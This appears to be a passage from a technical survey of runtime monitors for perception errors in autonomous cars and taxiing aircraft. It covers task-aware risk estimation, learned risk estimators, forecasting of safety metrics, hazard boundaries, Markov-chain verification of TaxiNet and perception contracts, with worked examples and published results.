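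Hoxha and colleagues also tested both designs on overhead pictures drawn from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with a 90% guarantee for a randomly chosen moment. One safety rule held at 96% of the time steps. The direct design certified 85.0% of all steps, and 98.5% of its certificates were correct, but it certified 31.9% of the steps at which the rule was broken. This does not violate the guarantee, because broken steps were so rare that the false certificates made up only 1.3% of all steps. They also calibrated for the worst moment in each episode, which extends the guarantee to the whole episode. That eliminated false certificates for every rule tested, but the share of steps certified fell to 52.0% for this rule. For another rule, which held 62% of the time, the share fell from 32.6% to 4.3%.

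## Judging at runtime whether an error endangers the plan

A car that brakes for every perception error often stops unnecessarily. Suppose that monitors detect one error a minute and that one in a thousand of these errors endangers the car. The car would then stop about 60 times an hour, but a stop would be necessary only once every 17 hours or so, on average.

A task-aware monitor is meant to respond only to the rare error that endangers the car's plan. To do this, it has to estimate what would happen if the car carried out its current plan given what is actually around it, whereas OOD and OMS monitors assess the component's input or output.

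### Plans under the detected and the true scene

Researchers first made this comparison offline, to grade object detectors. Standard scores count a missed parked car in the distance as heavily as a missed car braking just ahead. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) instead run a planner twice on the same moment of a recorded drive, once with the objects that people labelled and once with the detector's objects. The detector's score depends on how much the two plans differ.

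Their planner is a network trained on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a collection of labelled drives in Boston and Singapore. From the map and the objects of the past two seconds, it computes how probable it is that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it, at quarter-second steps over roughly the next four seconds. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

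PKL = Σ D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the first sum runs over the future time steps, P(x) is the probability of square x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero. Suppose there is one time step and only two squares, one before a crossing and one beyond it. With a pedestrian in view, the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a parked car instead and they change to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005.

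When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes, PKL penalised the deletion more if the vehicles were close or fast, while the hand-designed nuScenes score barely changed with either. When PKL and standard scores disagreed about a scene, people shown the scene sided with PKL 79% of the time. This suggests that PKL's ranking of mistakes usually matches human intuition, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts collisions.

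PKL measures how much an error changes the planner's decisions, not how dangerous the change is. A phantom car that makes the planner brake hard gets a bad score whether or not another car is following. The score also depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises engineers to verify the planner first and to compare scores only from the same planner.

A moving car cannot compute PKL because P requires the true objects, so a runtime monitor has to replace them with a guess.

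### A guess at the true scene

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, base the guess on evidence of a fault. Their design has three parts:

1. A fault detector identifies which part of the perception system has failed and how.
2. A scene generator uses this diagnosis and the remaining sensor data to construct one or more plausible alternatives to the perceived scene.
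3. A risk estimator compares the current plan's risk in the perceived scene with its risk in the plausible ones, and raises an alarm if the difference is large.

Suppose the radar detects an obstacle ahead, the camera network misses it, and the fusion software uses the camera's result. The perceived scene then shows an empty road. The fault detector registers the disagreement and infers from successive measurements that the radar is right, so the generator adds the obstacle back to the scene. Because the radar measures position and speed but may not identify the object, the generator might produce one scene with a car and another with a pedestrian.

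The fault detector comes from an earlier paper, *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022). It represents diagnostic information about the perception modules as a graph and infers which faults could explain the inconsistencies between their results. In simulated drives with Apollo, it outperformed the baselines and required negligible computation.

The design works only if at least one module's output is correct. If the camera and the radar both miss the pedestrian, their outputs agree, and the generator has no evidence for constructing the true scene.

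Antonante and colleagues check the car's existing plan against the generator's plausible scenes instead of using those scenes to make a new plan. They argue that this is easier, because there may be many plausible scenes that differ greatly from one another, and planning for all of them would be impractical and might give a poor plan.

### Relative scenario risk

The risk estimator starts with Trajectron++, a network that predicts how other road users will move. It samples many possible futures for each scene, assuming that the car follows its current plan. A cost function then assigns higher numbers to riskier futures. The experiments use two cost functions. One is based on time to collision, with a cutoff at three seconds. The other, Momentum-Shaped Distance, adjusts the distance between two road users for their relative speed and direction.

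Let A be the plan's cost in the perceived scene and B its cost in the plausible scenes. The relative scenario risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

This is the probability that the plan is too risky in the plausible scene, given that it is acceptable in the perceived one. No fixed threshold θ would suit both a motorway and a traffic jam, so the estimator sets θ from the perceived scene, as the cost that A stays at or below with probability p, for example 0.9.

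Suppose the detector correctly detects a car cutting in ahead but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. A monitor with a fixed risk threshold would raise an alarm because of the car, although the perception error is harmless. The relative scenario risk stays low because the car appears in both scenes.

The moving threshold also has drawbacks. If the perceived scene is already dangerous, θ is high, so an error that adds to the danger may not raise an alarm. On a quiet road, θ may be so low that a missed vehicle raises nearly every cost above it without endangering anyone. The three-second cutoff in the time-to-collision cost protects against such false alarms, since every future without a collision in that time counts as equally safe.

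### The bound behind the alarm

The estimator cannot compute R directly. A and B are related because most of the traffic is the same in both scenes, but Trajectron++ samples each scene separately, so the samples are not paired. The copula, the function that links two separate distributions to their joint distribution, is unknown.

A lower bound on R needs no copula. Write v for P(B ≤ θ). The probability that both costs stay at or below θ cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities, p and v. Dividing by p gives the conditional probability that B is acceptable, so

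R ≥ 1 − min(p, v)/p.

If p = 0.9 and v = 0.05, R is at least 0.944, however A and B are related.

The remaining problem is that the estimator knows p and v only from samples. With n samples, a standard result guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the sampled share of costs below any threshold differs from the true share by no more than

ε = √[ln(2/α)/(2n)].

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, ε is about 0.039. The estimator allows for this error twice, in setting θ and in estimating v. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that the estimate is within a stated distance of the truth with a stated probability.

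With p = 0.9 and an alarm threshold γ of 0.9, the rule works as follows:

1. Sort the 1,000 perceived costs and take the 939th smallest, because 0.9 + 0.039 = 0.939.
2. Count the plausible costs at or below that value, divide by 1,000 and add 0.039.
3. Raise an alarm if the result is below p(1 − γ) = 0.09.

The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if at most 51 of the 1,000 plausible futures have a cost no higher than that of the 939th perceived future. If 30 do, the lower bound on R is 1 − 0.069/0.9 ≈ 0.92, and the monitor raises an alarm. If 100 do, the bound is about 0.85, and the monitor stays silent.

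This condition is hard to meet. If a missed car would cross the path in half of the predicted futures and stay well clear in the others, R is near 0.5 and the monitor does not respond, although few drivers would accept those odds. It may respond later, when it is clearer where the other car is heading but less time remains. Antonante and colleagues suggest using several alarm thresholds with different mitigations, so that the system could react mildly, such as by slowing down, when the risk is lower.

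The guarantee covers only sampling error. If Trajectron++ mispredicts what the other drivers will do, or if none of the plausible scenes resembles the real one, the bound still holds, but only for the wrong distributions.

At p = 0.99, the published rule appears to fail. With 1,000 samples, its first step requires a cost that at least 102.9% of the perceived samples stay at or below. No such cost exists, so the lower bound on R is zero and the alarm can never go off. Avoiding this would require ε below 0.01, which takes about 15,000 samples from each scene. But Antonante and colleagues report their best results at p = 0.99 with 1,000 samples, and the proof in their appendix does not address the problem. Their software may use the highest sampled cost in such cases, which would produce alarms without the stated guarantee.

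### A test on 100 scenarios

The test used 100 hand-designed scenarios in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The perception system missed an object in 35 of them and reported a non-existent one in 30. In another 30 it got the state of a traffic light or an object's orientation, speed or size wrong, and in the last five it misjudged the car's own position. Other cars reacted to the test car, but pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths. A monitor should have raised an alarm only in the 24 scenarios in which a collision occurred.

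Antonante and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One raises an alarm if the predicted probability of a collision is above a threshold and higher in the plausible scene than in the perceived one. The other uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works out whether two vehicles could collide within a fixed time if both tried to. The results for relative scenario risk below use Momentum-Shaped Distance, and most of the alarm counts follow from the published rates:

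| Monitor | Scenarios with an alarm | Collisions caught | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 42 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 5.28 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.95 | 34 | 23 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 5.18 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 27 | 22 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 4.72 s |
| Collision probability, threshold 0.99 | 79 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 4.33 s |
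| Reachability | 94 | 23 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 7.10 s |

A monitor that raised an alarm in every scenario would also have an F1 score of 0.39, so the reachability baseline was no better than a permanent alarm, and its long warning time means little. Relative scenario risk was much more selective. Its best setting was chosen on the same 100 scenarios that produced the scores, but its advantage doesn't depend on the questionable value of p = 0.99, because F1 was already 0.79 at p = 0.95.

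Antonante and colleagues say that the collision-probability baseline does worse partly because it doesn't account for the dependence between the two scenes. Their alarm rule doesn't model this dependence either, because the lower bound uses only the two separate distributions. The improvement more likely comes from the threshold that adapts to the perceived scene, and perhaps from the cost function.

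More seriously, the experiment did not test the fault detector or a realistic scene generator. The researchers made the plausible scenes by adding random errors to the simulator's true data, with standard deviations of 0.2 metres in position, 0.1 radians in heading and 0.1 m/s in speed. The monitor therefore had the missed car's position to within a few tens of centimetres. With data that accurate, the automated car could have planned directly from the corrected scene. The results show that the risk estimator can separate dangerous errors from harmless ones once something else has found the error and worked out the true scene.

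The median warning was 3.03 seconds, shorter than the mean of 4.72 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 2.3 seconds, so the median warning would be enough on a dry road. Each check took 0.29 seconds on average on a powerful desktop computer, and the same car travels 4 metres in that time. The predictor, Trajectron++, took 0.22 of those seconds, and Antonante and colleagues expect a faster one to remove most of the delay.

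### Worst-case motion

Reachability analysis raises so many alarms because it checks what could happen rather than what is likely to happen. Two cars in neighbouring lanes could nearly always collide within a few seconds if both drivers tried to. The method is attractive because engineers can compute the answers in advance and store them in a table, so the baseline took only 0.01 seconds per check. It also misses no possible collision if its model of vehicle motion covers everything that vehicles can do.

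Another version of reachability takes the car's plan into account. It computes the missed vehicle's forward reachable tube, the set of all states it could reach within a time limit, and flags any plan that enters the tube. Suppose the missed vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s². After three seconds it will be between 8 and 44 metres further on. The tube also includes everywhere it could have been before then, so it covers the whole stretch from its present position to 44 metres ahead. The method therefore flags a plan to cross the road just in front of that present position in three seconds' time, even though the missed vehicle will have passed by then.

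Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, used both versions as baselines for a learned monitor called SPARQ. They note that the version in which both cars seek a collision does account for timing. But it assumes the monitored car steers towards the collision, so it cannot assess the car's actual plan.

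### A learned risk estimator

SPARQ replaces the scene generator, the risk estimator and a planner for recovery manoeuvres with one network. Its inputs are the perceived scene, a fault detector's estimate of what perception missed, and a candidate plan. It classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is safety-critical, SPARQ can score a batch of alternatives at the same time and return a better one.

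Chakraborty and colleagues created the training data from recorded traffic in Las Vegas. They usually removed a real vehicle from a recorded scene, had a planner generate trajectories for the edited scene, and scored those trajectories in a scene that still contained the vehicle. The score is based on ranked rules, with avoiding collisions first, then staying on the road, then obeying traffic lights. The network takes the edited scene and the missing vehicle's state as inputs and learns to predict the score in the full scene.

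On held-out scenes, the results for the safety-critical class were:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 42 |
| Reachable tube, missed car at constant speed | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 100 |
| Reachable tube, missed car may change speed | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 100 |
| Both cars seek a collision | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 100 |

SPARQ had far fewer false alarms than the baselines but missed 8% of the safety-critical plans. The tube that allows for changes of speed missed only 1%. It is surprising that worst-case methods missed any. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that the baselines used a more restrictive model of how cars can turn than the one used to produce the correct labels. This difference also favours SPARQ in the comparison, because SPARQ learned from those labels.

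SPARQ scores about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for relative scenario risk. Much of the time saved probably comes from simpler predictions rather than from the network, because the conventional rule-based software that produced SPARQ's training labels takes only 0.05 seconds for the same task. That software assumes that vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians walk at constant velocity. SPARQ also has no counterpart to the PAC bound, and making it robust to unfamiliar places and driving styles is still future work.

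In one example, perception missed a car ahead, and SPARQ proposed changing lanes to the left. In another, no plan was safe because there was a kerb on one side and a vehicle on the other, so SPARQ proposed breaking a less important rule by driving off the road to get past the missed car. The reachable tube ruled out both manoeuvres and allowed only a complete stop.

Both examples, like all the training data, rely on a fault detector that supplies the missed vehicle's state. Chakraborty and colleagues also used SPARQ without one, giving it every possible position for a missed vehicle in one scene and mapping the results. A vehicle missed near the car made the plan safety-critical, while one at the edge of the map made no difference. A car could use such a map to decide which areas to check again with its other sensors.

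A conference version, *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds closed-loop tests in two simulators, CARLA and Isaac Sim. Adding SPARQ to a planner made driving five times safer but reduced the planner's performance by 10%. The ratio doesn't show how safe the resulting driving was, since a fall in accidents from 50% of drives to 10% would also be a fivefold improvement. When researchers trained SPARQ only in simulation and applied it to the recorded Las Vegas traffic, safety improved by 10%.

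*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perception output instead of rejecting the plan. It relies on a perception contract, which here is a set of possible true states for each output, estimated from data. In CARLA, the car completed all 54 test scenarios safely with perfect perception but only 9 with the learned component. With the correction, it completed those 9 and 33 more. In the remaining 12 of the 45 scenarios that needed correcting, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set. The plausible scenes of Antonante and colleagues must likewise include the true scene.

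### Forecasting the safety metric

Errors in predicting other vehicles' movements are in one respect easier to judge than missed objects, because the car can see a second or two later how the other vehicle actually moved. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* presents a monitor for such errors, which checks whether the cost of the car's plan is rising.

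Sharifi and colleagues do without a diagnosis of the error altogether. For the taxiing aircraft, they forecast the safety metric y, which reaches zero when the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline. The forecast for the next h time steps is

ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+h) = g(h, recent values of y, recent outputs of the component, x),

where x describes the conditions of operation, such as the runway, the cloud cover and the angle of the sun. A deep network learns the function g from simulated runs. It needs no access to the component's weights or training data.

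The network forecasts a probability distribution, and the monitor uses its upper tail. Suppose the aircraft is 3.5 metres off the line, so y = −1.5. The median forecast for three seconds ahead is −0.4, which is still safe, but the 95th percentile is +0.2. A monitor set to that percentile raises an alarm because the forecast chance of leaving the safe zone is more than 5%. The relative scenario risk monitor, as configured in the test, raises an alarm only when the risk is over 90%. Neither threshold follows from the method. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which is little if the aircraft stops on an empty taxiway.

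Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car, in experiments that took more than 7,500 GPU hours. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that accepts both fixed conditions and changing measurements, was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, meaning those within the minimum time needed to react. Its delay and memory use were acceptable. Forecasting further ahead is harder, especially for networks that predict one step at a time and feed each prediction into the next, because errors accumulate.

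The same study forms part of a doctoral thesis by Sharifi (2024), *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, which scores violation forecasts with F3, a version of the F1 score that treats recall as three times as important as precision. A monitor with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.95 has an F3 of 0.87, while one with the two figures swapped has an F3 of 0.52, though both have an F1 of 0.66. By F3, relative scenario risk would have done slightly better at p = 0.95 (0.92) than at p = 0.99 (0.91), so the best setting depends on how the researchers weigh a missed collision against a false alarm.

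Forecasting works for the aircraft because y comes from satellite positions, independently of the camera network. It is harder to apply to collisions. If y is the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the car measures it with a detector that has just missed that pedestrian, the recent values of y are wrong and the forecast may look safe. The method also doesn't isolate the component's contribution, since a strong crosswind could push y towards zero even if the network's estimates were perfect. This hardly matters for preventing an accident, but an engineer who wanted to know whether the network was at fault would still need a replay.

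### Hazard boundaries

Engineers can also work out before deployment which combinations of conditions and component outputs are dangerous. The line between the safe and unsafe combinations is called the hazard boundary. In a simple case it needs only school physics. Take the earlier car that brakes at 6 m/s² once it estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away. An overestimate of e metres delays braking until she is 20 − e metres away, and the car needs v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so the boundary is

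e = 20 − v²/12.

The car can tolerate an overestimate of 3.9 metres at 50 km/h and 9.7 metres at 40 km/h. A 5-metre overestimate is therefore harmless at 40 km/h but causes a collision at 50 km/h.

Real boundaries have many more dimensions, including the weather, the route, the number of vehicles and pedestrians, and a sequence of component outputs. Testing each combination requires a slow simulation. Pedestrians in the simulator may also move at random, so the same combination can end safely in one run and in a collision in the next.

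Sharifi developed MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a search method for this problem. It uses cooperative co-evolution, a form of evolutionary search that divides a large problem into parts and evolves a separate population of candidates for each. One population contains driving scenarios and the other contains sequences of component outputs. Each candidate has to be simulated together with candidates from the other population, and it is kept if the pairs lie close to the boundary. The method treats the boundary as probabilistic to account for randomness in the simulator.

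In tests on a simulated car, MLCSHE found distinct boundary solutions more effectively and efficiently than an ordinary genetic algorithm. These solutions are combinations that lie close to the boundary and differ sufficiently from one another. Counting them is a sensible way to measure search, but a monitor also has to judge the combinations between them. As Sharifi points out, similar inputs to a deep network can lead to very different outputs, so engineers can't assume that everything near a safe combination is safe.

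At runtime, a monitor can use a hazard boundary to calculate how large an error the system could tolerate, but not to tell whether the detector is wrong. In the braking example, the monitor has the car's speed but not e. Based on the speed, it can require stronger evidence that the distance estimate is right at 50 km/h than at 40.

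## Predicting system behaviour from a component's errors

A hazard boundary gives the size of error that a system can tolerate, but not how often the component makes such errors or how often they end in harm. For a conventional system, engineers can sometimes calculate these frequencies from a mathematical model of every part. They have good models of controllers and vehicles, but a perception network with millions of weights is too large for this kind of analysis, and nobody has a precise model of what a camera will record in every kind of weather.

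One way around this is to replace the camera and the network in the model with a table of how often they produce each error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance and heading relative to the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline (the limit in the earlier taxiing example was 5 metres) and point within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

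### Three positions

A much smaller version shows how the calculation works. Suppose the aircraft can be centred, off-centre or off the taxiway, and at each step the network reports either "centred" or "off-centre". After a correct report, the controller keeps a centred aircraft centred and brings an off-centre one back to the centre. If the network reports a centred aircraft as off-centre, the controller steers it off-centre. If the network reports an off-centre aircraft as centred, the controller does nothing and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

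Let p be the probability of a misreading at each step, and let c and o be the probabilities that the aircraft is centred or off-centre. One step later, these are

c′ = (1 − p)(c + o) and o′ = pc,

and the probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway has grown by po. Starting from c = 1 and repeating the step 20 times gives about a 16% chance of leaving the taxiway if p is 10%, and about 4% if p is 5%. Halving the error rate cuts the risk by a factor of nearly four because the aircraft leaves only after two misreadings in a row.

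Such a model is called a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state.

### The TaxiNet model

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The central band covers 1.6 metres on either side of the centreline, and "straight" covers headings within about 11.7 degrees. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it put each true state into each band. Machine-learning engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

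| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left (2,101 images) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become the transition probabilities of the perception part of the model. TaxiNet chose the right heading band for 70% of the images and the right position band for 62%.

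The rest of the model consists of ordinary logical rules. The controller has one for each pair of estimates, such as turning right if the aircraft seems to be centred but pointing left. The dynamics have one for each state and command, such as moving one band to the right if the aircraft is pointing right and goes straight on. A program called PRISM combines these rules with the error probabilities and computes the chance that the aircraft reaches a forbidden state within a chosen number of steps.

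Almost all the risk in the first three steps comes from one sequence of events, which is short enough to work out by hand. An aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller turns it right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet so often reads a straight heading as left. The aircraft is now one band to the right and pointing right. The controller should turn it back, but sends it straight on with probability 0.199, and then does so again from the outermost band with probability 0.172. The probability of the whole sequence is

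0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009,

so the aircraft has a chance of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway within three steps. The network's size plays no part in the calculation. PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps on a laptop.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison between two versions of the system. In the model, one command moves the aircraft by a whole band, which is cruder than real steering. Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat errors in position and heading as independent to keep the model simple, although a badly lit image could easily degrade both estimates.

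The counts are also subject to sampling error. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but if the true error rate were about 1 in 700, roughly one in twenty samples of this size would still contain no such error. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a second program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the system's risk. FACT could analyse no more than four steps in two hours, and they had to leave out the transitions with zero counts to get that far.

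### A guard on the network

They also added a monitor, which they call a run-time guard. They ran a decision-tree program on a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron values in TaxiNet's last hidden layers that accompanied bad estimates, defined as more than 1 metre or 5 degrees out. One of the resulting rules had eight conditions, such as a particular neuron being below 1.711. It matched 755 images, and TaxiNet's estimate was bad on all of them.

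The guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected rules. It passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%). On those, TaxiNet's accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard lowered the probability of both violations, leaving the taxiway and turning too far. Its gains at each step are small, but they multiply when several steps have to go wrong. Calculated from the published error rates, the three probabilities in the sequence above fall to 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111, so the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. The chance of turning more than 35 degrees within two steps falls from 1.0% to 0.4%.

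After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection, regardless of the previous ones, so the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In practice, water on the lens would probably cause the guard to reject the next image too, making aborts far more common. Treating the images as independent may also overstate the guard's usefulness, because a second image taken a moment later often has the same fault.

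### When error rates depend on conditions

The calculation assumes that the images are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The three-position example shows how much this assumption matters.

Suppose the 10% misreading rate is an average of 2% in bright light and 18% in the dark. The chance of leaving the taxiway within 20 steps is then 0.7% in bright light and 42% in the dark. If airports relied on the 16% calculated from the average rate, one that operates only by day would reject a safe system, and one that operates at night would badly underestimate the danger.

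Errors that persist from one step to the next can also make a system failure more likely without changing the confusion matrix. Suppose each misreading is followed by another with probability 30% instead of 10%, while the average misreading rate stays at 10%. The chance of leaving the taxiway within 20 steps then rises from 16% to about 35%.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address the first problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set and found that the network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each set. In their method, a scenario is one lighting condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20.

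The scenarios can be joined in any order without repeating the whole analysis. For each scenario, let b be the list of failure probabilities from every starting state, and let A be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each safe state to each other safe state. The failure probabilities for scenario 1 followed by scenario 2 are

b₁ + A₁b₂,

which is the chance of failing in the first scenario plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. Computing A and b for all the TaxiNet scenarios and those of a second case study, a model racing car, took about seven minutes, and combining them took a fraction of a second.

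The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios. In each column, the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated condition and could otherwise start anywhere on the taxiway.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
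| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled model, which follows the 2023 method, overstates the risk tenfold in continuous bright light and understates it in continuous darkness. The order of light and dark also matters, because the controller needs good estimates to straighten out an aircraft that starts badly. It gets them if bright light comes first, but in the dark the aircraft may never recover.

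The racing car, which estimates its position with a laser scanner, had a chance of failure of at most 6.9% over four right-hand bends and at most 33.8% over four left-hand ones. An engineer could let it race clockwise and keep it off anticlockwise tracks until the network is better at left turns.

Often nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any of them, no single scenario fails with a probability above ε, and an aircraft that survives the scenario is again in the set. After k scenarios in any order, the chance of failure is then at most

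1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For TaxiNet in unpredictable light, Watson and colleagues found such a set with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, which is too high to be reassuring. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten scenarios is under 10%. They advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

The method still assumes that errors within a scenario are independent once the aircraft's state is known, so persistent errors remain a problem. An engineer could add the previous reading to the state, as in the 35% calculation, but would need images recorded in sequence to estimate the rates. Modelling gradual changes in lighting would also require more than two scenarios.

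### The weakest assumption

Besides assessing how safe the aircraft is with a given network, engineers can use the same model to work out what any network would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives this condition automatically.

The reasoning follows a rule engineers have long used for conventional software. If the controller and aircraft are safe whenever perception meets condition A, and perception meets A, then the whole system is safe. A program can prove the first part because it involves only conventional components. Proving the second part is infeasible for a large network and a camera, so a monitor checks it during operation.

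To find A, the program works roughly as follows:

1. Check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. If it isn't, the fault lies in the controller, and no improvement to the network will fix it.
2. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and find every sequence of events that ends in a violation.
3. Work backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbid that estimate at that point.
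4. Merge situations that produce the same observations. If a forbidden outcome is possible in any of them, forbid it in all of them.
5. Allow everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that a perception component keeps the system safe if and only if it meets the assumption.

In the three-position example, the weakest assumption is that the network never reports an off-centre aircraft as centred. The assumption allows it to report a centred aircraft as off-centre, since one needless correction does no lasting harm. The network's overall error rate would count both mistakes equally.

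A monitor can check this condition directly only if another sensor supplies the aircraft's actual position. Otherwise, the program can derive a version of A that refers only to the network's estimates.

In the example, the monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from the controller's earlier commands. This works if the aircraft starts on the centreline and always moves as the model predicts. The first report of "off-centre" must then be wrong, and the controller's response moves the aircraft off-centre. If the next report is also "off-centre", it is right, and the controller's response brings the aircraft back. The aircraft is therefore in danger only if a report of "centred" follows an odd number of consecutive "off-centre" reports. The sequence "centred, off-centre, off-centre, centred" is safe, while "centred, off-centre, centred" triggers an alarm at the third report, before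 the controller acts on it.

If a gust of wind can push a centred aircraft off-centre at any step, the monitor can no longer calculate the position. Any report of "centred" could then be a dangerous mistake, so the condition rules out all such reports, and the monitor would raise an alarm at the first one, even in normal operation. A condition on the estimates alone is always at least as strict as one that also uses the actual states, and how much stricter depends on how predictably the vehicle moves.

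Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the assumptions they generated for the taxiing aircraft were small enough for people to understand. They used TaxiNet's measured error rates to calculate how often a monitor based on these assumptions would raise an alarm, so developers can judge before deployment whether the monitor would interfere too much. The guarantee applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that it moves like the modelled one, and only if the system still has a safe action available when the monitor raises an alarm.

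### Perception contracts

A perception contract describes the errors that a component may make in each situation. For every true state x of the system, the contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted outputs. If the car in front is really 25 metres away, for example, the set might include every estimate from 20 to 32 metres. A valid contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: the component's output is always in the permitted set for the true state.
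- Correctness: whatever output in the set the controller receives, its response keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

Widening the permitted sets makes the conformance condition easier to meet and the correctness condition harder to meet. Engineers can prove correctness by analysing the controller, but they have to test conformance on data.

A contract of this form cannot be used during driving because it starts from the true state, which is unknown. The correction method from *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore inverts the contract. Given an estimate of 30 metres, the inverted contract returns all the true distances that could have produced it, perhaps 23 to 35 metres. The controller then assumes the most dangerous of these and brakes as it would for a car 23 metres away.

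The researchers learned the inverted contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, so running it repeatedly on the same perception output gives a spread of possible true states.

The tests used a cruise-control system that also keeps the car in its lane. The unsafe scenarios were the 45 with fog or rain, and the correction made 73% of them safe. Completion time was on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe simply by crawling or stopping.

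The overall figure combines quite different results for the three steering controllers. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with a simple geometric controller, 12 of 15 with the second controller and only 6 of 15 with the third, although the perception software, the weather and the roads were the same. This may be because the controllers steer the car into different positions, some of which the training data cover poorly. If so, an engineer who changed the controller would have to test conformance again.

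The safety proof requires the component to conform to its contract at every step. On test data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the component violated the contract in about one of every eleven cases. Most of these violations evidently did no harm, but the 33 successes are an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

The proof also requires that any action safe in a more dangerous state is safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for following distance, since braking hard enough for a car 23 metres away is also enough for one 35 metres away. It's less convincing for steering. A sharp right turn could save a car near the left edge of its lane but push a car slightly right of centre out of it, even though the second car was in less danger.

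### Confidence in several assumptions

A proof of safety usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor can rarely tell for certain whether each one holds. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds and combining these probabilities into a single measure of confidence that the proof still applies.

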